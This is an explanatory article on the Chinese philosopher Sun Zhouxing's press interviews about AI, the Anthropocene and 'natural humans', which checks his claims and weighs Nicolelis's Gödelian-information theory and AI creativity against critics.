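# Sun Zhouxing's press interviews on AI and the human future

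## Who is Sun Zhouxing, and where does he speak to the public about AI?

Sun Zhouxing (孙周兴) is a Chinese philosopher and translator who works mainly on the German philosophers Friedrich Nietzsche (1844–1900) and Martin Heidegger (1889–1976). He is a professor at Zhejiang University in Hangzhou, where he directs the university library and an Institute for Future Philosophy. In recent years he has also talked to newspapers and online magazines, most of them in Shanghai, about what artificial intelligence and biotechnology will do to human beings. He argues, roughly, that technology now determines the conditions of human life, that machines will surpass people both physically and intellectually, and that people will therefore need art and philosophy more.

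### From translation to future philosophy

Sun's standing in China rests on his editions of Heidegger and Nietzsche. Su Manyi (苏蔓薏, 2026), who interviewed him for the Shanghai business news outlet Yicai (第一财经) in *来自哲学与艺术的思考* ("Reflections from philosophy and art"), credits him as chief editor of a 30-volume Heidegger and a 14-volume Nietzsche. She writes that no Chinese reader of either philosopher can avoid his translations. Sun had to coin many terms for this work. For Heidegger's late term *Ereignis*, which English translators often render as "event of appropriation", he settled on *benyou* (本有). His undated German lecture *Sein und Transzendenz* ("Being and Transcendence") is about the long Chinese argument over how to translate these two terms. He also has a book in German, *Logos, Tao und Ereignis*, whose subtitle couples Heidegger with "future thinking". PhilPeople, an online directory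 of philosophers, lists a 2025 journal notice of the book.

He gave the German lecture as a professor at Tongji University in Shanghai. In March 2021, Jiang Haofeng (姜浩峰) still introduced him as a Tongji distinguished professor in *技术与未来是一道哲学难题* ("Technology and the future are a philosophical puzzle"), published in the magazine Xinmin Weekly (新民周刊). By September 2022, Zhejiang University's staff pages listed him in the School of Philosophy, with German philosophy, the philosophy of art and the philosophy of technology as his fields. He probably moved between those two dates. *孙周兴：什么是AI最后的剩余？* ("Sun Zhouxing: what is AI's last remainder?"), a July 2026 item in the Shanghai daily Wenhui Bao (文汇报) (Sun, Li and Wang, 2026), lists his library and institute posts. Su Manyi met him on the Tongji campus, so he may still have some tie to the university.

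Two ideas, one from Nietzsche and one from Heidegger, underlie everything Sun tells the press. Nietzsche held that the highest values of European culture, including God and absolute truth, were losing their hold on people, and he called the outcome nihilism. Sun agrees and considers technology a main cause. From Heidegger he takes the idea that technology is first a way the world appears to people and only then a set of tools. In Heidegger's example, a power station on the Rhine makes the river appear as a supplier of water power, and people who live among such plants come to see everything, including themselves, as stock to draw on. Someone who holds this view will not expect much from advice to use the tools wisely, because the tools have already shaped what the user wants and notices.

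Both ideas appear in plain language in an interview that Sun gave to the online magazine Yitiao (一条) and that the portal Sina carried as Global Robot News's (机器人全球资讯) *浙大教授孙周兴：人类被AI取代的未来，还远吗？* (2026) ("Zhejiang University professor Sun Zhouxing: is the future in which AI replaces humans still far off?"). He says new technology is weakening a system of values that "natural humans" (自然人类) built up over 2,500 years. This is his term for human beings as they were born and formed before modern technology began to remake body and mind. He also describes AI as a system of calculation that people entered long ago through their computers and phones, and he warns readers against picturing it as a humanoid robot. Heidegger made a similar point about the Rhine and its power station.

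Sun calls his programme future philosophy (未来哲学). It starts from technology and the future instead of from traditional metaphysics, which he regards as finished. According to Wang and Wang (2026) in *Interpreting Heidegger in China*, he reads Heidegger out of concern for a crisis of modernity with two connected parts, nihilism and the dominance of technology. He then argues that civilization has entered a technological age and that philosophy has to begin again from that fact. He makes this argument in three books, *The Prelude to Philosophy of the Future*, *The Philosophy of the Anthropocene* and *The Reasons for an Active Life*. The Anthropocene (人类世) is a proposed geological epoch in which human activity leaves a lasting mark on the Earth's strata.

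Sun argues that since the middle of the nineteenth century people have been losing the experience of time as a straight line, and with it the confidence that science carries them steadily forward. He proposes instead "circular time", which he develops from Nietzsche's eternal recurrence (the thought that everything that happens will happen again) and Heidegger's early account of the future. He pairs it with "concrete space", which is space as people live in it rather than as geometry abstracts it. If he is right, nobody can defend a new machine merely by calling it progress or condemn it as a step backwards, because there is no straight line along which to move forward or back. This may help explain why he tells Yitiao that worry is useless and cheering is childish.

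Future philosophy also starts from the individual. Sun treats the philosophy of existence as a precondition for it, because in that tradition the question of how a single person should live comes before the question of what human beings essentially are. Wang and Wang contrast this with the work of Zhang Xianglong (张祥龙), the other leading Heidegger interpreter of Sun's generation, who drew on Confucian thought and put the family before both the individual and the collective. They regard Zhang's scheme as an indirect criticism of Sun. The criticism has some force against the press interviews, where Sun's favourite example is the individual artist trying to make something a machine has not already made, and where he hardly mentions parents and children. Wang and Wang are sympathetic to Sun. They explain where his concepts come from but do not test his claims about technology against evidence.

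Sun's scholarly method relies on "duality", by which he means keeping two sides of a thing in view without reducing one to the other. This is different from the binary of computer code, which he has recently begun to criticize. He told Su Manyi that future civilization should move to ternary (三进制), which codes with three symbols instead of two, and that he had an article on the subject on the way. In November 2026 he also planned to put the trilogy in order and start writing on philosophical psychology, including counselling and therapy.

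### The public texts and their dates

At least one of Sun's books grew out of his public talks. Jiang quotes him as telling a symposium in November 2020, "In recent years I seem to have caught an 'illness'," by which he meant that he talked all over the place. *The Philosophy of the Anthropocene*, which the Commercial Press in Beijing had just published, collects about 200,000 characters of those talks. Sun said he had never managed to revise them until the pandemic left him bored enough at home to do it. He therefore developed much of his theory in front of audiences, rather than working it out in private first and then simplifying it for lectures and interviews.

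Five texts in the popular press record what he has told the public since. Jiang's article is the earliest, and the Yitiao interview comes next, despite the date on it. Two short lecture videos followed in July 2026, both from Sun's talk "Humanity and AI Technology" at a Fudan University philosophy conference. The first is the Wenhui Bao item on AI's last remainder, and the second appeared on Sina as Shangguan News's (上观新闻) *AI时代认知外包，孙周兴：预感感知未来时，如何教和学？* (2026) ("Cognitive outsourcing in the AI age, Sun Zhouxing: how to teach and learn when we sense the future in advance?"). Su Manyi's interview is the latest and the longest. It took place on the day Anthropic announced that its mathematicians, working with the company's model Claude, had proved the Riemann hypothesis, so Sun was speaking with very recent AI in mind.

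The Sina copy of the Yitiao interview is dated 6 July 2026, but that is the date of a repost. The interview itself appears to date from 2024, some time after February. The interviewer names ChatGPT, the image generator Midjourney and the video generator Sora as marvels of "these two years", and Sun calls them recent talking points. OpenAI first showed Sora in February 2024. The introduction cites a McKinsey report from "last year" on the automation of 60 to 70 per cent of current work, and those figures match McKinsey's June 2023 report on generative AI. Sun also mentions that the pandemic is over, as people did in those years.

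The dates of the two interviews matter because Sun describes AI differently in each. He tells Yitiao that machine-made art is processing based on "big data". More than two years later, in November 2026, he tells Su Manyi that it is no longer right to think of AI as only recombining and optimizing existing material. Given that gap, it looks like he updated his view as AI advanced. If both interviews had taken place in the second half of 2026, the change would look like a sudden conversion or an inconsistency. In the still earlier 2021 article, Sun places the world in the period of "weak AI", far from strong AI.

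| Date | Outlet and source | Format | Occasion | Main theme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2021 | Xinmin Weekly, Jiang | Article on a books page, with quotations | Publication of *The Philosophy of the Anthropocene* | Technology and the future as a problem for philosophy |
| Probably 2024; Sina copy of 6 July 2026 | Yitiao, via Global Robot News | Written questions and answers | Third part of a sponsored series | Whether AI will replace people |
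| 2 July 2026 | Wenhui Bao, Sun and colleagues | Lecture video with short summary | 17th Fudan philosophy conference | What AI cannot take over |
| 8 July 2026 | Shangguan News, via Sina | Lecture video with short summary | Same talk | Teaching and learning when machines do the thinking |
| 29 November 2026 | Yicai, Su | Long joint interview with a painter | An exhibition in Shanghai | Art, creativity and work |

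### Formats and sponsors

The two lecture videos come with the least text and leave out the most. Each has a question in the headline and a summary of a few sentences. The first headline also gives an answer, "Gödelian information", which is the neuroscientist Miguel Nicolelis's term for information that living tissue carries and that, he argues, digital computation cannot fully capture. The summary ends with Sun's proposal that humanity move from a binary to a ternary system, without explaining why. In the Yicai interview, he had room to explain that binary thinking allows yes or no, when often there is also "I don't know".

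The second summary has a worse problem, because it doesn't make clear whether its opening claim is Sun's or an editor's introduction to the subject. It says that "cognitive outsourcing" (认知外包), or handing remembering, reading or reasoning to a machine, has a fatal hidden danger, which is that it shrinks the human brain. Sun's name first appears in the next paragraph. The summary gives no evidence for the claim.

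This compression is a house style, not unique to Sun. Shangguan News's *提出AI的时代之问，陈凡：最终指向人的全面自由发展* (2026) ("Raising the AI era's questions, Chen Fan: the final aim is people's full and free development") has the same "lecture-hall video" (讲堂视频) label as both items. That October item covers Chen Fan, another philosopher, speaking at the fortieth anniversary of a different Shanghai philosophy department. It also opens with several large questions and has the speaker's conclusion in the headline.

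Yitiao gave Sun far more space, in a commercial series that the magazine produced with Fudan's School of Philosophy and Telunsu (特仑苏), a milk brand. The series title means roughly "Better begins with asking". The interview opens with the fear of losing one's job and ends with how young people can become "better" versions of themselves, echoing the title. Sun's answers are gloomy and don't read like advertising, but the questions steer him from the fate of the species towards personal attitude. The introduction also overstates its lead statistic. According to the introduction, McKinsey forecasts that AI will gradually replace half of all jobs, but the 2023 report was about half of today's work *activities*. Most jobs include many activities and can survive the loss of some.

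The Yicai interview grew out of an exhibition by the painter Sun Yao (孙尧), who answers questions alongside Sun Zhouxing. Sun Zhouxing was the show's academic host. The venue, a biotechnology incubator in Shanghai's Zhangjiang district, houses an art space that he founded in 2018 with the incubator's chairman, Tang Chunshan. They named it Benyou, after his translation of *Ereignis*. At the opening he asked whether anything exists that numbers cannot express, and said that if nothing does, the art business is "over", using the English word. The interviewer, Su Manyi, writes a column on the art market, and she asks, among other things, whether AI will replace artists and whether art has to earn money. Sun Zhouxing's views on unemployment and the sharing of wealth therefore come after a discussion of painting, in a few sentences each.

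In the long interview, Su told Sun that many people think AI creates without consciousness and that only humans have aesthetic judgement. Sun argued for AI's creativity at some length, then admitted, "I haven't thought it through." Neither July summary includes such an admission, so someone who read only those would think he was more certain than he is.

When Sun speaks to people without a background in philosophy, he mostly leaves out the philosophers he studies. He mentions neither Nietzsche nor Heidegger in any of his answers to Yicai. Instead he cites scientists and public figures: Henry Kissinger and the physicist Stephen Hawking in 2021, Hawking again for Yitiao, Nicolelis at Fudan, and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton in November 2026. Sun's own expertise is in German texts, so much of the factual side of his message is second-hand, and facts are easily misstated in conversation. He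 tells Su Manyi, for example, that the German artist Joseph Beuys died in 1983, before the virtual age began, but Beuys died in 1986. The error doesn't affect his point about art, but he gives his figures on jobs and screen time just as casually.

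## What does he say technology is doing to human beings?

Sun begins by arguing that human activity has changed the Earth enough to show in its strata, and that the technology behind this change is now changing human beings too. He says natural humans are growing weaker, while a second, digital way of living is forming alongside bodily life. He thinks no power can resist this process, so he has little patience with either alarm or enthusiasm.

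### From the Earth to the human being

In *The Philosophy of the Anthropocene*, as Jiang reports, Sun gives six signs that the Earth has entered a new epoch:

- radioactive material from bombs and nuclear power stations, and especially from leaking nuclear waste
- carbon dioxide from fossil fuels
- concrete, plastic and aluminium in enormous quantities
- the reshaping of the land surface since industrialization
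- nitrogen from fertilizer
- the greenhouse effect

A geologist's list would be more precise. It would not list carbon dioxide and the greenhouse effect separately, because one causes the other. Leaks of nuclear waste are local, whereas the geologists who wanted a new epoch relied mainly on plutonium from hydrogen-bomb tests, which fell worldwide from the early 1950s and so marks the same date everywhere.

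Sun traces the idea of the Anthropocene to the Russian geologist Aleksei Pavlov in 1922. Liu Congqiang, Fang Chuanglin and Zhang Xiaoling (2025), in *人类世科学* ("Anthropocene science"), credit the chemist Paul Crutzen, who proposed the term in 2000. Both dates have some support. Pellizzoni, in *Anthropocene*, writes that Crutzen and the biologist Eugene Stoermer "coined, or better revived" the word. But Pavlov's term, usually "Anthropogene" in English, covered the whole Quaternary period, about 2.6 million years, rather than a recent epoch within it. Jiang's article credits Pavlov with the epoch, even though it has just warned readers not to confuse periods with epochs.

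Geologists have since rejected the proposal to make the Anthropocene a formal epoch. According to Chen Jie, Chen Shengqian and colleagues (2025), in *多学科融合下人类世内涵的多元化问题讨论与展望* ("The many meanings of the Anthropocene across disciplines"), the International Commission on Stratigraphy set up a working group in 2009 and rejected the formal unit in 2024. The group had wanted the epoch to begin in the mid-twentieth century. Herbrechter's *Anthropocene, Deep Time and Geological Posthumanism* reprints the brief for a January 2026 roundtable. The organizers write in it that the group itself decided against the term, but the group had made the proposal and its parent bodies rejected it.

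Sun made his case before that vote, and his phrase about proof that the Earth has entered the Anthropocene is now too strong. This weakens his argument only slightly, because nobody on either side doubted that the plutonium and the plastic were there, and Chen and colleagues note that scholars in many fields still use the term Anthropocene. Sun had also told Jiang's readers that technology and the future are an urgent question whether we live in the Holocene (the official epoch, which began 11,700 years ago) or the Anthropocene.

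Sun's claims about people are harder to support than his claims about the Earth, and they need separate evidence, since plutonium in lake mud doesn't show what is happening to human minds. In a scholarly article, *马克思的技术批判与未来社会* (2019) ("Marx's critique of technology and the society of the future"), he argues that AI and biotechnology are speeding up a double "technization" of body and mind, which will soon produce a new form of human being. In the interviews he calls this new form the technological human (技术人类), who is altered by technology and depends on it. The article is fairly hopeful, since Sun thinks the new civilization may come close to the future society that Marx imagined. He expresses much less of this hope in the newspaper interviews.

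For a general audience, Sun uses the example of money instead of Marx. Jiang retells a version based on the sociologist Georg Simmel's theory of money, in which metal coins stood in for goods, paper then stood in for metal, and online payment now stands in for paper. In the process, everything of value came to be expressed as a number. The question is then whether human beings will become virtual next. That is a good question for lay readers, but the argument behind it is weak. Money was a symbol from the start, so it lost little when it was no longer made of metal, but a human body isn't a symbol of anything. Sun makes a stronger point with a warning he takes from Kissinger, that an AI system may change how people think and what they value while it pursues a goal they gave it.

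Other scholars have independently made the same point. In *The Transhumanist Anthropocene*, Schütze and Latzer (2025) argue that the force with which humanity reshaped nature is now being turned on human nature. They blame transhumanism, the movement to improve human beings through technology, and its influence on how societies digitalize. In their account, particular people with particular visions are pushing the change, so other people could oppose them, whereas Sun seldom names anyone.

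### The weakening of natural humans

Sun tells Yitiao that human beings' natural powers will keep declining into what Nietzsche called decadence. His examples are mostly small and physical. He tells Su that people immersed in the virtual world are losing the use of their hands, and that hands are getting "shorter and shorter", though he can't mean that literally. Shangguan News's video summary mentions a shrinking brain, which would be a far more drastic example, but the claim may not be Sun's. Anthropologists disagree about whether the average human brain has shrunk since the Stone Age. If it has, the shrinking began thousands of years before phones existed.

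His strongest claim is that new technology, AI above all, will expose natural humans to a mortal risk (灭顶风险, literally the risk of water closing over one's head). He tells Yitiao that the public fears for its jobs, while scholars fear that robots will wipe out natural humans or that AI will bring dangers nobody can foresee or control. Jiang reports that he also said in 2021 that becoming immortal through AI would amount to the extinction of humanity.

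Sun uses "extinction" for two very different events, machines killing people and people changing themselves until no natural humans are left. Some people may be delighted with the second. Sun is undecided about gene editing, which he thinks might bring very long life but might also contaminate the human gene pool beyond control. Most of what he describes, from idle hands to edited genes, belongs to the second event, but "mortal risk" sounds alarming largely because it suggests the first. He never explains how machines would come to kill anyone, and relies on Hawking for that.

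According to Sun, Hawking asserted that humanity will die at the hands of robots, within a hundred years in Jiang's article and around 2100 in the Yitiao interview. Sun gives no source for either date. Hawking did say something similar, but weaker. He told the BBC in 2014 that full artificial intelligence "could spell the end of the human race". In 2015 he told a conference in London that computers would overtake humans within the next hundred years and that people had to make sure the computers' goals matched their own. Sun, or whoever he got it from, has probably combined the two statements, dropping the "could" and using the date when computers would overtake humans as the date of human extinction.

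He also mentions scholars who call AI humanity's "last invention". The phrase goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good, who wrote in 1965 that an ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people would ever need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. Good meant that the machine would do the inventing from then on, and the phrase took on its gloomier sense later.

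### Digital existence

Sun says that while natural humans weaken, people are starting to live in a second way, which he calls digital existence (数字存在). The "new humans" live both in their bodies and through their data. He begins with the phone, which he tells Yitiao has become an important part of the body and takes up about a third of daily life. He says he tells children not to play with their phones but can't control his own phone time.

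In the Yicai interview he says that humans spent 0.01 per cent of their time online in 1981, his second year at university, and over 60 per cent by 2024. He names no source, and both figures are much too high. The world had about 4.5 billion people in 1981, so 0.01 per cent of their time would equal 450,000 people online day and night. ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, then linked only a couple of hundred computers. Sixty per cent of a day is more than fourteen hours, but surveys from around 2024 found that the average internet user spent between six and seven hours a day online, and about a third of humanity was not online at all.

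The 60 per cent is also hard to reconcile with his own estimate of a third for the phone, which probably dates from the same year. The two are consistent only if he means the waking hours of someone who works at a screen and carries a phone, which describes a professor and many of his readers but not "humans". His figures are best read as loose expressions for "almost none" and "most of it". He is right about the direction, and a true figure of a quarter of the day would have supported his point nearly as well.

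Yitiao's interviewer asks Sun whether AI that can make images, voices and videos of things that never happened will leave everyone like the hero of *The Truman Show*, the 1998 film about a man who doesn't know that his home town is a television set. Sun replies that people always lived that way, because natural humans made up absolute truth with the help of philosophy and religion. He adds that Truman found the door but natural humans probably won't, because the digital world has its own logic, number system and sense of time, and anyone who judges it by the old rules will no longer know what is true.

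This is vivid but doesn't address the question. Whether philosophers invented absolute truth has little bearing on whether a politician said the words in a video, and people can often still settle that by asking who filmed it and who else was in the room. Sun's version also leaves out the film's producer, who built the set and profited from it, so the deception seems to be nobody's doing.

In *技术现象学视域下赛博格生存的考察* ("Cyborg existence in the light of the phenomenology of technology"), Wei Meng and Ma Delin (2026) agree with Sun that mobile devices have made a partly technical life ordinary, and they share his fear of nihilism. But they find that the technology has not fundamentally changed how people exist from day to day, and conclude that the "posthuman era" has not arrived. This is compatible with Sun's idea of a double life, since the embodied half continues, but hard to reconcile with his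 claim that logic, time and truth have all become different.

### Fate and the decision to stop

Sun calls the overall condition the rule of technology (技术统治), meaning that technology has taken over from politics and religion in determining how people live. The example he gives Su is a performance before the 2017 G20 summit in Hamburg, in which a thousand people caked in clay shuffled through the city like zombies. He interprets it as a protest against politics under the rule of technology. The performers spoke more about solidarity and political engagement, so the connection to technology is largely Sun's own.

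Sun is bluntest in his interview with Yitiao, where he says that no force can resist technology any longer and that it has become humanity's settled fate. He says it now looks like a system that runs by itself. To the question of whether Elon Musk, Nvidia's Jensen Huang or Bill Gates is driving it, he answers, "Yes and no."

He also gives Su two versions of a prediction. In one answer he says that AI is surpassing humans in both body and intellect and that nothing can be done about it, though people may also see it as a liberation. In a later answer he says his basic judgement is that AI will inevitably surpass humans in every respect "unless we decide to stop it".

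Events have lent support to his view on intellect. In 2021 he still placed the world in the age of "weak AI", and on the day he met Su, Anthropic announced that its mathematicians and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. He offers much less evidence on the body, only that AI can now imitate brushstrokes, which falls far short of nursing a patient or repairing a roof.

The "unless" is harder to reconcile with the rest. If no force can resist technology, it is unclear who the "we" that might stop it could be. Sun may have changed his mind in the two years or so between the interviews, but he says nothing to suggest it, and he makes the claim both with and without the "unless" in the same conversation.

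Heidegger can explain why Sun's "fate" leaves people some freedom, but he doesn't supply the decision to stop. Li and Hu (2025), in *Heidegger on Freedom and Technology*, argue that he was looking for a free relationship between human existence and technology, even though he thought modern technology reduces everything to resources. When Heidegger called technology a destiny, he added that this kind of destiny never simply compels. But the freedom he had in mind is a different way of living with technology, not a vote to switch something off. He would have suspected that the wish to master technology by decision was technological thinking too.

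A better reading is that people can't go back to living without technology, but they can give up particular uses of it. The first item on Sun's list is an example. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed in 1963 to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, and fallout declined steeply in the following years, a decline recorded in the sediment. The three governments kept their bombs, and AI would be harder to stop because far more people build and use it and a training run is easier to hide than an atmospheric nuclear test. But the test ban is enough to show that "no force can resist technology" is false as Sun words it.

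Sun also tells Su that natural humans can judge one another but may have no standing to judge something tens of thousands of times more powerful than they are. People who can't judge AI would have trouble deciding whether to stop it. Yet he tells Yitiao that everyone has a duty as a citizen to speak up about technology and its consequences. The two remarks are compatible if citizens speak up before AI becomes that powerful, which would make the decision urgent, though Sun doesn't draw that conclusion.

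### Two contrary views

In August 2026, the Shanghai news site The Paper published an interview with Virginia Dignum, an AI ethicist who heads the AI policy lab at Umeå University in Sweden, titled *技术并非"降临"人间，是人类价值选择与博弈的结果* ("Technology did not 'descend' on the world; it results from human value choices and contests"). She takes the opposite view of fate from Sun, though she was not replying to him. She rejects what she calls the myth of inevitability, the belief that AI is like the weather and people can only adapt to it. People make AI, she says, so they can decide what it is for and what it should not do. Before adopting it, they should ask "question zero", which is whether AI is the best option, what they would gain and lose, and what else they could do.

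She also asks who benefits from the myth. She thinks Mark Zuckerberg takes the present course of AI for granted in his open letter on "personal superintelligence", published that month, because this suits his company. By that reasoning, a philosopher who calls technology fate also helps such companies, even if he sounds gloomy.

Sun could answer that Dignum's own evidence supports him. She complains that many governments are rushing to apply AI everywhere without asking why. She regards this as a failure to choose, but he could call it the rule of technology. She also concedes that companies that have invested heavily in ever larger models find it hard to consider anything else. People make each of these decisions, but together the decisions may produce a result that nobody chose, as drivers produce a traffic jam.

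But cities can manage traffic jams in a way they can't manage the weather. Dignum's own comparison is the speed limit outside a school, which restricts how people drive in one place without changing the car's top speed. Sun's "unless we decide to stop it" overlooks the option of allowing some uses and forbidding others. Dignum is also sceptical about "surpassing", since her car already runs faster than she does and two people working together already know more than one. That is a fair reply to loose talk about machines overtaking us. She is less convincing when she says that AI finds patterns but can't understand real problems, because the list of things AI can't do keeps getting shorter.

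Wu Guosheng (吴国盛), a historian of science at Tsinghua University, is closer to Sun in background and in some ways a more awkward opponent. At the recent launch of a new edition of his lectures on the philosophy of technology, which adds a chapter on Heidegger, he described his attitude as "cautious optimism" (Shen Jiequn 沈杰群, *当AI开始替你思考，如何不沦为技术的"奴仆"* ["When AI starts to think for you, how not to become technology's 'servant'"], China Youth Daily, 2026). He agrees with Sun that people wrongly picture technology as a set of material tools, but he denies that it develops apart from people and under its own power, and he wants everyone to be its master.

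Wu's remark that there is no human nature beyond technology does the most damage to Sun's argument. Human beings became what they are through fire, clothing and writing. If so, the natural human never existed, and modern technology can't be destroying one. Even the 2,500 years of values that Sun sees crumbling reached us largely through writing, which is itself a technology.

Sun has a reasonable answer. He defines natural humans by the absence of *modern* technology, so he can grant them fire and books and still argue that editing a genome differs from anything a book does to its reader. He also doesn't idealize natural humans, whom he accuses of 2,500 years of self-deception. Still, in July 2026 he welcomed Gödelian information as what he called, according to Wenhui Bao, the scientific world's most favourable defence of them. But if he accepts that people have always been partly technical,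 then "natural" and "technological" are matters of degree, and he would have to say how much change is too much. He would also have to judge carrying a phone separately from editing an embryo, and in the interviews he tends to treat them as parts of the same story.

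## What does he think AI cannot take over?

Sun's defence of natural humans depends on an idea from neuroscience. In the lecture that Wenhui Bao summarized in July 2026, he asked whether there is any field AI cannot enter, and his answer was Gödelian information (哥德尔信息). He took the term from *脑机革命* ("The brain-machine revolution"), a book by Nicolelis, who is known for connecting brains to robots. Sun argues that living bodies also work through continuous processes and biochemical couplings, which carry the information of lived experience. His examples are art, philosophy and non-technical knowledge.

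Four months later he told Su that generative AI is a "living body" (活体) and that it already makes art, in one sense of the word. This seems to conflict with his earlier statement, and the extent of the conflict depends partly on what Nicolelis's theory establishes.

### Two kinds of information

Nicolelis worked out the theory with the mathematician Ronald Cicurel in *The Relativistic Brain* (2015). Pacífico and Dantas (2023), who reviewed the book for a Brazilian medical journal, describe Cicurel as a founder of the Blue Brain project, which tried to build a synthetic brain by reverse engineering, so Cicurel was attacking a goal he had once shared. Nicolelis Lab advertises the book as refuting the idea that any Turing machine could ever simulate the human brain's capacities. A Turing machine is the simple symbol-by-symbol computer that Alan Turing described in 1936, and with enough time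 and memory it can compute whatever a digital computer can.

A blog post, *Miguel Nicolelis and Ronald Cicurel on the Human Mind* (2016), summarizes the argument in roughly these steps:

1. Shannon information (香农信息), which takes its name from the engineer Claude Shannon, consists of symbols, and one can measure it without knowing what they mean. Gödelian information can carry meaning.
2. The brain uses both. Neurons fire in separate spikes, much like digital pulses. But bundles of nerve fibres also act as "biological coils" and produce electromagnetic fields, which vary continuously and act back on the neurons.
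3. Pain, perception, dreams and consciousness arise from these fields.
4. The information is part of the tissue. Nobody can copy it out, as one copies a program from one computer to another, because a brain has no software separate from its hardware.
5. No step-by-step procedure can work out what the fields will do, so a digital computer cannot reproduce a mind.

The name refers to the logician Kurt Gödel, who proved in 1931 that any consistent set of formal rules strong enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unproved. In a 2015 interview with Kathleen Miles for The WorldPost, Nicolelis said Gödel had shown that mathematicians need intuition, which a computer will never produce. Gödel's theorem doesn't show that, because it limits each fixed set of rules, and nobody has shown that people can reliably see the truths that lie beyond all of them.

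The news on the day Sun met Su makes this part of the theory even harder to defend. Anthropic announced that its mathematicians and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had failed to prove since Bernhard Riemann proposed it in 1859. The hypothesis concerns where a certain function equals zero, which governs how regularly the prime numbers are spread. A proof is a finite string of symbols, so it counts as Shannon information and doesn't refute the theory's claims about electromagnetic fields. But finding this proof was supposed to take the kind of insight that Nicolelis thinks only brains have.

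He also told Miles that a text composed by a computer would be dry, without metaphor, double meaning or irony, and that a computer would always respond to the same situation in the same way. Language models now write all three, and they often answer the same prompt differently because they choose words partly by chance. Nicolelis could reply that no experience lies behind a machine's irony, and he may be right. But then no one can use his theory to work out which human abilities are safe from AI, which is what Sun wants it for.

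### Is an approximation good enough?

The main objection to Nicolelis is that computers routinely deal with continuous processes, as precisely as the job needs. Sun tells Su that digital civilization began in 1948, when Shannon's paper on communication expressed information in binary and Norbert Wiener published *Cybernetics*. Shannon's paper is also the classic source for this objection, though Sun does not use it that way. Shannon showed that separate samples are enough to rebuild a continuous signal exactly, if the signal contains no frequencies above some limit and the samples come fast enough. He also showed that noise restricts a continuous signal of limited power to a finite number of bits per second. Brain tissue is warm and noisy, so the finest detail of its fields probably carries nothing that a neuron could use.

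According to *Turing is among us*, a Turing machine could in theory approximate every computational process invented so far as closely as one likes. Nicolelis would answer that the brain evolved rather than being invented. In The Mind of the Universe's *Miguel Nicolelis*, an interview from about 2016, he accepts that digital processes can approximate analogue ones but denies that they can "emulate" them. He adds that the brain keeps rewiring itself in response to the world, which a machine running on code could not do.

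The main question is whether a mind needs the exact process or only a close enough one. Nicolelis compares the brain to the weather and the stock market, which nobody can predict in detail. But weather is hard to forecast because small errors grow, and computers can still simulate storms that behave like storms. Similarly, a simulated brain might diverge from the person it copied within minutes and still work as a brain. The brain's ability to rewire itself is no obstacle in principle either, since a program can change its own connections, as artificial neural networks do when they learn.

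Nicolelis has a better point about the Church–Turing thesis, the claim that a Turing machine can compute anything a person could compute by following rules. He told Miles that Church and Turing never meant it to cover the natural world, and he is right that it doesn't settle what physical systems can do. In 1981, Marian Pour-El and Ian Richards proved that the wave equation, a standard equation of physics, can turn a computable starting state into one that no computer can calculate. But their starting state was highly artificial, and nobody has found anything like it in a brain.

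The theory might still be right about consciousness. The philosopher John Searle often pointed out that a simulated storm leaves nobody wet, and a simulated brain may likewise feel nothing. That would be important, but it wouldn't limit what the machine could write, paint or prove.

The experimental support is thin. *The Singularity Isn't Near and the Brain Can't Be Simulated* (Danaylov, 2015) introduces a conversation in which Nicolelis and Cicurel offer 23 predictions that could falsify their theory. According to the blog post, they predict that the biological coils stop working in deep sleep and under anaesthesia, and that more complex brains need more white matter. Both predictions could come true in a brain that a computer could simulate, so neither tests the claim Sun relies on. Pacífico and Dantas, who admire the book, note that the theory needs extensive experiments.

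The fields are also extremely weak. Nicolelis's chapter on the theory in *The True Creator of Everything* (2020) is subtitled "It All Comes Down to One Picotesla of Magnetic Power". The Earth's magnetic field is about fifty million times stronger, and people can still think inside hospital scanners, whose fields are far stronger than the Earth's. This doesn't disprove the theory, because a steady external field may not disturb a rapidly changing internal one. But Sun credits this defence of natural humans to the scientific world, which suggests the theory has much wider support than it does.

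### The "living body"

Sun's November argument starts with AI painting. In the first half of 2026, Pan Yunhe (潘云鹤), a former president of Zhejiang University, guided an exhibition of AI-assisted oil paintings that drew on a database of 600,000 works. Sun asked the painter Sun Yao how many paintings he had seen in his life, suggesting ten thousand or five thousand. Sun Zhouxing finds AI painting immature, but he is impressed that it can combine the single viewpoint of Western perspective with the shifting viewpoints of Chinese painting. He says its creativity doesn't even come from the experts who built it.

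Sun argues more generally that generation (生成) brings variation and chance, so AI can surprise people and is in that respect a living body. He adds that if unexpected change counts as art, AI is making art. These systems do surprise their makers, but dice and landslides also surprise people, and neither is alive or makes art. A living thing keeps itself going by taking in energy and repairing itself, which an image generator doesn't do. His conclusion about art also depends on defining art as unexpected change, which few people would accept.

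His next example is the Game of Life, which the mathematician John Conway devised in 1970. It runs on a grid of cells, each either alive or dead. A live cell survives to the next step if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes alive if exactly three are. All other cells die or stay dead. These rules produce patterns that crawl across the grid and patterns that create other patterns. Conway guessed that no finite pattern could grow for ever and offered fifty dollars for an answer. A group at MIT won the money within months with a "gun" that fires moving patterns without end.

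Sun says the Game of Life shows that algorithms may create life, but "alive" in the game is only a name for one of a cell's two states. The game does show that simple rules can have results their author didn't foresee, which is what his argument about creativity needs. It also undercuts his own explanation, because the game involves no chance once someone has set the starting pattern.

The strongest example is move 37, which AlphaGo, a program by Google DeepMind, played against the Korean champion Lee Sedol in the second game of their match in March 2016. Sun, who takes the story from a lecture by Geoffrey Hinton, says that the professionals present all thought it a terrible move, that nobody had ever played it before, and that it later proved to have helped AlphaGo win. This is roughly accurate, though "all" is an overstatement, because Fan Hui, the European champion, soon called the move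 beautiful.

According to Sun, Hinton concluded that one can't deny AI creativity and intuition. That is reasonable, since AlphaGo's move was new and good, and experts didn't expect it. Sun goes further and says the move can't be explained without consciousness, but DeepMind can explain it quite well. It trained AlphaGo to predict the moves of strong human players and then had it play against itself millions of times. During a game, the program proposed likely moves, searched ahead and estimated its chances of winning from each position. That process can find a move people would rarely consider, whether or not AlphaGo was conscious.

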